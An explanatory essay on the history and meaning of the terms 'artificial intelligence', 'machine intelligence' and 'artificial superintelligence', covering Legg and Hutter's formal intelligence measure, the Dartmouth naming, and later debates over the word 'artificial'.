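# "Artificial superintelligence" or "machine intelligence": how the terms were chosen and what the choice changes

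## What "machine intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence" mean

Machine intelligence is the intelligence of machines, at any level of ability. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human beings in virtually every domain. A chess program is machine intelligence but not ASI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. People who discuss AI far beyond human ability mostly say "artificial superintelligence", or just "superintelligence", although "machine intelligence" is older and some prominent writers preferred it.

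In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term has the same statutory meaning as the old one. Under that meaning a chess program presumably counts as Super Intelligence, whereas researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than any human.

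### A working definition of intelligence

There is no standard definition of intelligence, for people or for machines. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring, for example, defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which is hard to refute but of little use for assessing a machine.

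The two computer scientists nonetheless found that most entries on the list describe an agent (anything that takes in information and acts on it) that interacts with some environment, has a goal there, and copes when the goal or the surroundings change. They condensed this into one definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition suits a discussion of machines because it doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, defined intelligence in much the same way in his entry, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He wrote that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

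People who think that real intelligence requires understanding will find this definition too thin. Legg and Hutter consider learning and understanding implicit in it, because an agent without them could not do well across many different environments. Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to use the word for, and Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct.

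### Machine intelligence, with a chess program as the test case

Legg and Hutter turned their one line into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, with no ties to silicon or to neurons. An IQ score would not do, because it ranks a person against other people, and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude while the whole field keeps moving. So they chose an absolute measure. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

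$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, including a goal expressed as rewards, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward stays bounded. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

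Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does badly on this measure because it excels at chess but is hopeless in every other environment. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of chess is 1,000 bits long and that no environment gives a total reward above 1. Perfect chess then adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to Deep Blue's score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Now take a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, picks the best one nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. If it gains just 0.01 in a single environment with a ten-bit description, that adds about 0.00001 to its score. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the crude learner above Deep Blue. They think this is reasonable, since they set out to measure general intelligence and Deep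 Blue has almost none.

The term "machine intelligence" applies even to Deep Blue, which scores near the bottom of the scale. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, is at the top because it maximises $\Upsilon$ by definition. Nothing on the scale marks the human level. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would even outscore some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain specialises in human senses, and they leave the question open. They write of the "universal machine intelligence that a human has", so they can hardly have meant the word "machine" to exclude people.

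Legg and Hutter admit that the measure has a serious drawback. No algorithm can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody can work out a real system's score. They offer the measure as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

"Artificial intelligence" means much the same as "machine intelligence". It refers to both a research field and the systems the field builds. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a typical current definition of it as the development of computer systems that can perform tasks which typically require human intelligence. Like "machine intelligence", the phrase sets no minimum beyond that, so a chess program qualifies under either name.

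### Human level and beyond

An absolute scale is little help in judging whether a machine could do a person's job. The remaining terms all describe machines by comparison with people.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Authors differ on which human and how many tasks they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person as its standard. The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured by tests in ten cognitive domains. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent of the way to AGI on those tests and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57 percent, with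 long-term memory among the critical gaps. Forecasters who use different standards may give different dates for AGI even if they agree on all the facts.

More evidence about what the systems can do may not resolve disagreements about these terms. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also each circulate a working definition that fits their own plans.

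Genewein and colleagues argue that if intelligence runs along a continuum, someone who studies what comes after AGI needs a wide gap between AGI and ASI but not an exact border.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean any intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, whether or not anybody built it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a superintelligence that somebody built.

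"Exceeds humans" also leaves open which humans. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually everything. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably does better in a tenth of the time or less. The limit on technology is necessary because a human team without one could build an ASI and give it the problem, and no machine would ever qualify.

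*The economic alignment problem* sets a lower bar for ASI, requiring abilities that surpass those of human beings in virtually all domains. It adds that an ASI can potentially set its own goals, which concerns autonomy more than ability. A machine that is somewhat better than the best individual in every field but less capable than a whole research community would be ASI by this definition but not by Genewein's. So even people who agree that ASI is "far above human" may have quite different machines in mind.

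The chess program meets neither definition because it lacks breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts a grid by Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, that shows the distinction. The rows grade a system's performance against skilled adults, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The top row is for systems that outperform every human. Its narrow column lists Stockfish, a modern chess engine, as "Superhuman Narrow AI", and its general column lists "Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", with a note that it did not yet exist. Stockfish already has the most depth, or skill at a given task, that the grid can record.

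The grid places Deep Blue one row below superhuman, as a "Virtuoso" at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, whereas *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats it as an early case of superhuman performance. This difference in depth doesn't affect whether Deep Blue counts as artificial superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues exclude even AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

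### Origin, substrate and level

A label for an intelligence can describe its origin, its substrate or its level. Origin is how the intelligence came about, whether by design, training, growth or evolution. Substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as silicon chips or living neurons. Level is how capable it is, which people usually judge against humans.

The term "machine intelligence" specifies what kind of thing is intelligent, but not how intelligent it is. "Artificial superintelligence" refers to a particular level of intelligence in something people made.

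| Term | Origin | Substrate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | open | a machine | any |
| Artificial intelligence | made by people | open in principle, computers in practice | any |
| Artificial general intelligence | made by people | open in principle, computers in practice | roughly human, across most cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | open | open | far above human in virtually all domains |
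| Artificial superintelligence | made by people | open in principle, computers in practice | far above human in virtually all domains |
| Machine superintelligence | open | a machine | far above human in virtually all domains |

The difference between being made by people and being a machine shows only in unusual cases. If engineers grew a brain from living cells to their own design, it would be artificial, but few people would call it a machine. A detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer would be a machine, though most of its design would come from evolution. People built all the AI systems now in use, and all of them run on computers. The particular computer matters little, and Genewein and colleagues list the ability to move the same AI to any sufficiently powerful machine as an advantage of digital intelligence. Because current systems are both artificial and machines, writers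 can use "machine" and "artificial" interchangeably for long stretches without confusing readers.

Replacing "ASI" with "machine intelligence" loses the level of intelligence that "ASI" specifies. Genewein and colleagues describe a "continuum of machine intelligence" that leads up to the theoretical maximum, and they use "ASI" for a region high on it. Legg and Hutter, who did the most to give "machine intelligence" an exact meaning, both coauthored the report, so they evidently saw no conflict in using "ASI" too.

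### Why "super", and why "artificial"

"Artificial superintelligence" and "machine intelligence" therefore differ in scope, because only the first specifies a level of intelligence. The direct counterpart of ASI is "machine superintelligence", which changes only the first word. Explaining why people say "artificial superintelligence" instead of "machine intelligence" means explaining both why they needed a word for the level and why they put "artificial" before it when "machine" was available.

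They needed a word for the level of capability once they began to talk about systems beyond humans. "Machine intelligence" covers Stockfish, a spam filter and a machine that outperforms an entire research field, so nobody can use it to aim for, warn about or forbid only the last of these. Most definitions of "AGI" stop at about human level, so that term can't replace "superintelligence" either. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes organisations that already treat AGI as a waypoint and use "superintelligence" for what comes after it. Some authors extend "AGI" beyond human level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "full" AGI for systems that work at or beyond expert level on roughly all human intellectual tasks, but it keeps "superintelligence" as a separate term for a system capable of feats that no human or collection of humans could manage.

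The "artificial" in "artificial superintelligence" comes from the field's name. McCarthy and his colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and the field and later terms kept the word. *The economic alignment problem* lists artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as three levels of capability, so the A doesn't distinguish between them. "Narrow AI" already meant the same thing as ANI, but ANI matches the other two abbreviations. Genewein and colleagues spell out ASI as "artificial general superintelligence", which is the full form of AGI with "super" inserted.

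The evidence that writers used "artificial" out of habit is circumstantial, because a writer who had weighed both words and deliberately preferred "artificial" would produce the same series of abbreviations. Still, inheriting the word from earlier terms is enough to explain the pattern. "Machine superintelligence" would have referred to almost exactly the same systems, but its abbreviation would have started with a different letter.

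## The word "artificial" and the complaint that it means fake

The field got its name in August 1955, when four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on what they called artificial intelligence. They were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The four expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer.

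The proposal does not explain its title. In Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* (2023), the linguist Mark Liberman notes that the phrase appears repeatedly in the proposal without quotation marks or capitals. He infers that people already used it in conversation, or that the authors thought its meaning was obvious. A reader of the blog found the phrase in a 1951 science-fiction story about a metal giant with "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". McCarthy vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the name somewhere, but nothing connects him to that story.

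### McCarthy's reasons

McCarthy explained his choice several times, mostly decades later. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he warned that he was writing from memory and had not looked at any documents. He and Shannon had earlier decided to collect papers for a book about their shared interest. Shannon wanted a modest title to avoid seeming arrogant, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. They called the book *Automata Studies*, and many of the papers struck McCarthy as pedestrian. Most were about automata theory, the mathematics of abstract computing machines. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *John McCarthy* (2024), only one or two had much to do with his chief interest.

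So when McCarthy had to name the summer project, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", meaning to announce the goal openly. He repeated the phrase nearly twenty years later, and in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) he added that the organisers had hoped to focus the participants' attention. Shannon had objected to any such name for the book, but he signed the proposal.

McCarthy also chose the term "artificial intelligence" to keep away from cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in the 1940s. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays edited by Brian Bloomfield, McCarthy wrote that he thought cybernetics' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and that he didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

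Money may also have influenced the choice of name. Historians often quote McCarthy as saying, in a televised debate in 1973, that he invented the name while trying to get money for the summer study. The debate was about a survey of AI by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, which led to a lean period for the field in Britain. *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (AIAI, University of Edinburgh, 2017) lists Donald Michie, Richard Gregory and McCarthy as the other speakers. McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), define AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and how they work in humans or animals.

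The remark about money fits the circumstances, since the name was in the title of a request for $13,500. But an applicant had no obvious reason to expect a bold name to raise more than a modest one, and Shannon had feared that a bold name would seem arrogant. McCarthy also remembered the finances imperfectly, recalling in 1987 that he had asked for $15,000 and received $7,500.

None of these reasons counts against "machine intelligence". That name would have announced the goal just as openly, and it has no more to do with automata theory or Wiener than "artificial intelligence" does. Shannon used the phrase "mechanized intelligence" in his part of the proposal. McCarthy explained at length why he wanted "intelligence" in the name, but said very little about why he put "artificial" in front of it. He came closest in the Bloomfield review, where he said that, as the term suggested, the group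 considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, but "machine" would have conveyed that too.

### Rival names

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Nilsson (2010), a history of AI by one of its early researchers, quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck as writing that neither man liked the new name, "artificial intelligence". For years afterwards they called their own work "complex information processing".

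The disagreement was partly about what they were studying. Newell and Simon wanted to understand human thinking, and they compared their program's output with records of students working through logic problems. McCarthy remembered them as the only participants who studied human behaviour. "Complex information processing" could describe a person and a computer equally well, which suited psychologists who hoped to use computers to explain people. Newell and Simon also used "simulation of cognitive processes", which refers to modelling the human mind.

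According to the University of Sydney (2024), Shannon preferred "automata studies", but McCarthy had already seen that name attract too narrow a range of papers. "Complex information processing" is too broad, since it also covers things the Dartmouth group did not want to study, such as a large company's payroll software.

### Samuel, Altman and Trump

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer at the workshop, had written a program that learned to play checkers. He objected to the name in a remark that McCorduck reports and Nilsson reprints: "The word artificial makes you think there's something kind of phony about this". He added that the name could make it sound as though nothing about the work was real. His worry about the research's reputation had some basis. IBM tolerated his checkers program without being interested in AI, as McCarthy recalled, and from 1959 until about 1983 did not tolerate AI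 at all.

By McCarthy's account, the only people at Dartmouth with results from computer programs were Samuel and the team of Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, while he and Minsky "had theories". So the known objections came from people who already had working programs. They may have cared more than the others that the name didn't cast doubt on whether the work was real.

Sam Altman made a similar complaint in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. In a two-part blog post called "Machine intelligence", he argued that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and that governments should regulate its development. He explained in a footnote that he preferred "machine intelligence" because "artificial" seemed to him to imply that the thing was not real or not very good. Once somebody developed it, he wrote, there would be nothing artificial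 about it.

Altman thought that people were too quick to dismiss the danger. He complained in the same post that they change the definition of machine intelligence whenever a program becomes good at something, as they had with chess, and that they write off existing systems as mere tricks. A name that suggests a poor imitation would make such dismissals easier. But he evidently didn't consider the problem serious enough to keep "AI" out of OpenAI's name.

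President Trump objected to the word "artificial" at an AI summit in Washington in July 2025. The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI—and It's Nuts* reports that he said he couldn't stand the word, disliked anything artificial, and thought the technology was "pure genius". When the audience laughed at his suggestion to change the name, he told them he meant it.

He returned to the subject on 29 September 2026, when he announced an executive order to make "super intelligence" the official American name. According to the Hindustan Times, he compared "artificial intelligence" to "fake news" and then considered calling the fake news "artificial news", a joke that depends on "artificial" and "fake" meaning the same thing.

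Altman and Trump disliked the word for much the same reason but wanted to replace it for very different purposes. Altman wanted to persuade governments to regulate a technology he thought could kill everyone. Trump was promoting the technology, which he called "superior" and "supreme", and he promised never to stifle its growth. Someone who thinks "artificial" undersells AI could be worried or enthusiastic about it.

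### Artificial light and artificial flowers

The complaint is right about only one sense of "artificial". The philosopher Robert Sokolowski illustrated two senses with light and flowers in his 1988 essay "Natural and Artificial Intelligence". Artificial light is real light that people have made, whereas artificial flowers are made of silk or plastic and only look like flowers.

One way to tell the senses apart is to delete the adjective and see whether the sentence is still true. A room with artificial light has light, but a vase of artificial flowers has no flowers in it. "Fake" reliably fails this test (a fake diamond is not a diamond), so it can replace "artificial" only in the second sense.

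The philosopher John Haugeland drew the same distinction with diamonds in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). A simulated diamond is an imitation, whereas a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. He suggested "synthetic intelligence" as a clearer name for what AI researchers hope to build. He described their goal as "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" (quoted in a list of definitions from Georgetown University).

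Whether "artificial" means fake depends on the noun it describes. Light from a lamp has the physical properties that make something light, so its source doesn't matter. A flower has to grow on a plant, so a silk one isn't really a flower. Whether artificial intelligence is more like the light or the silk flower depends on what makes something intelligent. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, then a machine with that ability is intelligent regardless of how it came about. If intelligence also requires conscious understanding, and machines can't have any, then artificial intelligence is fake in the same way a silk flower is.

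This is why arguments about the word tend to repeat the argument about whether machines can think. One of the essays that McCarthy reviewed, by S. G. Shanker, calls the idea of artificial intelligence a "category error", meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing. McCarthy found it odd that Shanker never made clear whether he was claiming that computer programs must always do worse than humans at some activity, and suspected that he wasn't. If McCarthy was right, the two men could have agreed on how well a program did any task and still disagreed about whether it was intelligent, and replacing the word "artificial" wouldn't have settled that disagreement.

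Altman's other worry, that "artificial" implies "not very good", is easier to deal with because people can measure quality. Stockfish wins real games of chess, even against the best human players, so it is hard to call it a poor player even if one denies that it understands chess.

Taken literally, Altman's claim that there would be nothing artificial about a superhuman machine is false, because people would build it. Trump's "it's not artificial" is false for the same reason. But both men were complaining about what the word suggests, and a listener can hear "fake" even when the speaker means "made". We can tell from three men's remarks that some people hear it that way, but we can't tell how many do.

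"Artificial" was once a compliment, but it had come to suggest fakery long before computers existed and McCarthy and his colleagues chose the word. It goes back to the Latin *artificium*, "skill", which combines the words for art and making. Liberman found a 1792 commentary on Euclid according to which a simple problem requires no "artificial intelligence", apparently meaning expert understanding. In *The Degeneracy of Aristocracy* (1907), William Allen Sturdy used the phrase at least eight times to mean a kind of unnatural trickery.

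### What the founders meant by "simulate"

The proposal makes the ambiguity worse with its central conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". In everyday English, a simulation is usually not the real thing. A simulated hurricane produces no real rain, and by the same reasoning a machine that simulates intelligence might have none. Readers who take the conjecture this way will naturally take "artificial" to mean "fake", as in artificial flowers.

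But the proposal also uses "simulate" in a more technical way. It argues that if a machine can do a job, programmers can make a computer simulate that machine. A computer that simulates an adding machine actually adds the numbers, but a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. The conjecture leaves open whether simulated thinking is more like the addition or the hurricane. Elsewhere, the proposal says that a "truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself, so its four authors seem to have expected real intelligence.

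A more careful formulation came later, defining the artificial intelligence problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Nilsson includes this sentence among his extracts from the proposal, but in the typescript of McCarthy and colleagues it belongs to an appended mailing list. The list includes people who had "participated in or visited" the summer project, so it must be later than the proposal of August 1955. Minsky similarly defined the field as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men" (quoted in Bolter 1984, *Artificial Intelligence*).

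Both definitions require a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and leave open whether the machine is intelligent. Shanker could have accepted that a program met this standard without withdrawing his objection. Researchers could therefore work under the name "artificial intelligence" even if they disagreed, or had no opinion, about which sense of "artificial" was correct.

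Simon noticed that one of his own preferred terms also suggested fakery. His group had favored "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes", but he found that the dictionary meanings of "simulate" include "counterfeit" and "pretend". He describes this in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, in a passage that Man Without Qualities' *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) reproduces from a later edition. "Artificial" at least has an innocent sense in ordinary use, which Simon adopts in the book to mean made by people rather than occurring in nature.

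### The Chinese word *rengong*

German has the same ambiguity as English, since *künstlich* can describe both electric light and silk flowers. Chinese mostly avoids it. The Chinese term for AI is *rengong zhineng*, in which *zhineng* means "intelligence" and *rengong* combines the words for "person" and "work". *Rengong* also describes artificial lakes, which hold real water. For artificial flowers, people usually say *jia hua*, and *jia* means "fake". The Chinese term for "fake news" also uses *jia* rather than *rengong*, so Trump's joke would be hard to translate. He told reporters that President Xi "loves" the new name, but Chinese speakers have much less reason than English speakers to object to the old one.

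*Rengong* has its own ambiguity, because it can mean "done by people" as well as "made by people". In China, a caller who wants to leave an automated telephone menu asks for *rengong*, meaning a person.

People can be suspicious of human handiwork without having a word like "artificial". An 1889 English book on the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* uses "artificial intelligence" for something undesirable. In the comments on Language Log, Jonathan Smith traced the original Chinese sentence and found no close equivalent in it for either English word. The sentence contrasts the capacities that come from heaven with those that come from people, and recommends cultivating the first kind.

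### Why the name survived

McCarthy explained that researchers gradually accepted that it was important for the field's name to state their long-term goal. He also thought the name had helped them win support. In the spring of 1958, he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, and Wiesner was enthusiastic. McCarthy believed they would have gotten a blank stare without the Dartmouth project. He credited the project with naming the subject, but it also brought the researchers publicity, so it is hard to say how much the name itself helped.

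McCarthy also claimed that the organisations that resisted the name longest contributed little to the subject. He had chosen the name, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Newell and Simon are counterexamples, since they avoided the name for years and he called them the stars of the Dartmouth workshop.

Newell eventually accepted the name. In a passage that Nilsson quotes, he told his colleagues to "cherish the name artificial intelligence", and argued that, like the name of any science, "it will grow to become exactly what its field comes to mean". Physicists still use the word "atom", which originally meant something that cannot be cut, although they have been splitting atoms for decades. If Newell was right, researchers could make "artificial intelligence" sound less phony by building systems that worked.

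Simon was more resigned to the term "artificial intelligence". He thought it was here to stay and that it might be easier to "cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". He misremembered it as having been coined at MIT. He expected it to eventually become so idiomatic that it would no longer attract "cheap rhetoric".

Simon's prediction has largely come true among researchers. They write "AI" without thinking of artificial flowers, which is easier because the abbreviation hides the word "artificial". The prediction has held up less well in politics, where Trump was still comparing the name to fake news more than half a century later.

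A replacement would also have to be much better to be worth the trouble, because anyone who uses it has to explain that they mean AI and gains little unless many other people switch at the same time. Altman could change the word in his own blog post, but he couldn't make a whole field follow him. The president can at least order federal agencies to switch.

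## "Machine intelligence" in use, from Turing to the expert surveys

Altman's preferred name has a long British history. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory near London. Two years later his paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" introduced the game now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

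The 1950 paper opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that an answer should begin with definitions of "machine" and "think". But he distrusted ordinary usage as a guide to either word, so he replaced the question with the imitation game and counted only digital computers as machines. He did not need to explain why he wrote about machines rather than something "artificial", since he wanted to know whether a particular kind of device could think. He also never had to choose between the two names, because he died in 1954, the year before McCarthy and his colleagues wrote their proposal.

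In a letter that *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes, Turing called thinking machines "another species of the thinking genus". He was only half serious, and was teasing critics who felt sure that humans were superior to everything else in nature. Still, if a thinking machine differs from a person as one species differs from another, it is a real thinker, not an imitation like a silk flower, and "machine" only describes which kind of thinker it is.

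### Michie's department

Donald Michie befriended Turing when both were breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He later studied medicine and became a geneticist. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) traces the university's AI research to a small group Michie started in a flat in 1963, while he was Reader in Surgical Science.

According to the British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence*, Michie preferred the name "machine intelligence" for the field and used it for almost everything he ran. He directed a Diploma in Machine Intelligence Studies from 1965 and co-founded a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. The IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie* lists a personal chair of machine intelligence from 1967. He also founded the book series *Machine Intelligence*, which reached nineteen volumes according to the University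 of Edinburgh's *Donald Michie Home Page*. The fifth volume included Turing's "Intelligent Machinery", unpublished in his lifetime.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called "artificial intelligence" "not an entirely happy" term because it was biased towards artefacts. He wrote that the goal of the research was a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found", and such a theory ought to cover brains as well as computers. Samuel had worried instead that "artificial" sounded phony. Michie's objection applies equally to "machine intelligence", since a machine is also an artefact, yet that term was in the name of the department he gave as his address.

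Michie's circle used both names. Bernard Meltzer, who worked at Edinburgh, became the founding editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1970, and in 1971 he and Michie published the sixth volume of *Machine Intelligence*. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) studied a conference on the social implications of machine intelligence research that Michie organised at Lake Como in June 1972. She found that participants used "machine intelligence" and "AI" as synonyms. McCarthy, for example, wrote "AI" in his planned speech. Michie later proposed an Edinburgh course with "machine intelligence" in its title and a segment on "social aspects of AI".

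### The Lighthill report

The founders of Michie's department disagreed about its purpose. According to Howe, Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computer models to understand the mind. Gregory left in 1970. The university then turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, and Michie's group became the Department of Machine Intelligence within it.

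The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the work, heard about the quarrels and asked Lighthill to review the field. He called his survey "Artificial Intelligence", and it appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with comments by Michie and others. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories by its long-term motivation. Category A, as McCarthy noted in his review, stood for "Advanced Automation", which meant replacing people with machines for specific purposes. Category C was using computers to study the nervous system, and category B was building robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill supported A and C but thought little of B, which included Michie's robots.

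During the lean decade that followed, Edinburgh used the name "artificial intelligence" for its department rather than switching to "machine intelligence", even though Lighthill had put the former in his title. In 1974, after an internal review, the university replaced the School with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and moved Michie's work into a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. The department kept its name until 1998.

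Lighthill probably had little to do with this. By Howe's account, the university chose "artificial intelligence" for the School before the report existed. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* dates the School to 1973, the year the report was published. If that is right, the report could have influenced the name. But Howe blames both reorganisations on tensions among senior staff, and neither source suggests that anyone was worried about the wording. A reasonable inference is that "machine intelligence" had come to be seen as Michie's label. Powell notes that Lighthill's report was especially critical of Michie's research, so the label would have given other people little protection.

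The report probably had more effect on the language of British officials. When the government launched the Alvey programme in 1983 to fund advanced information technology, the officials in charge avoided "artificial intelligence" and wrote "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". One explanation is that Lighthill had made the old name embarrassing. Another, from Howe, is that people needed a term for practical systems that combined AI with methods from other disciplines. Both may be right. The officials coined a new phrase even though "machine intelligence" was available.

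### Journals

Some journals have "machine intelligence" in their titles without treating it as a different subject from AI. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* has appeared since 1979 and is a leading journal for computer vision. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published its first issue in January 2019. Synced's *Online Journal Nature Machine Intelligence Goes Live* (2019) quotes the journal's scope as "artificial intelligence, machine learning, and robotics", and the publisher's page also lists artificial intelligence and robotics.

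The mission statement that Synced quotes expresses hope for "visions of intelligent machines" that can inspire and serve humanity, but doesn't explain the choice of title. The publisher may have wanted to avoid confusion with the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, though this is a guess. Thousands of researchers signed a petition against the new journal because of its fees, not its name, and prominent ones such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun pledged not to write or review for it.

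### How Legg and Hutter built their measure

Michie and the journals used "machine intelligence" as another name for AI. In 2007, Legg and Hutter gave it an exact meaning, with a formula that scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight.

In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they couldn't assume that a machine would understand instructions, just as a trainer can't explain a trick to a dog. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

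The second step is to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900, so the ranking depends on how many rounds are counted. Researchers usually deal with this by shrinking rewards by a constant factor for each round of delay, but the scores would then depend on the factor chosen. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a factor by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

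The third step is to combine the results. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They wanted agents that follow this principle to do well on average, so they weighted each environment by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its program.

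A toy case with only two environments, simplified from games in their paper, shows how the parts combine. In the switching game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round and earns $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if its choice differs from the previous one. The first round pays nothing, so an agent that always switches earns $\frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = \frac12$ in total. In the slide game, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest or climb. Resting in round $k$ pays $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing pays nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round and earns $2^{-k}$ if that is round $k$. Resting forever earns $\frac1{16}$ in total, whereas climbing at every opportunity earns $\frac14 + \frac1{16} + \dots = \frac13$.

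Suppose the shortest program for the switching game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the slide is 5 bits. These lengths are unrealistically short but keep the numbers manageable. The weights are then $\frac18$ and $\frac1{32}$.

| Agent | Reward from switching | Reward from slide | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to switch, never climbs | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 |
| Never switches, learns to climb | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 |
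| Learns both | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 |

The agent that learns both games ranks first whatever the weights are. The order of the other two depends on which game has the shorter program. If the program for the slide were 3 bits long and the one for the switching game were 5, the climber would score 0.042 and the switcher 0.023.

Program lengths depend partly on which computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. In the toy case, though, two bits are enough to reverse the order.

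Other critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Without that reason, there is no basis for preferring Legg and Hutter's ranking to the rankings that other weights would give.

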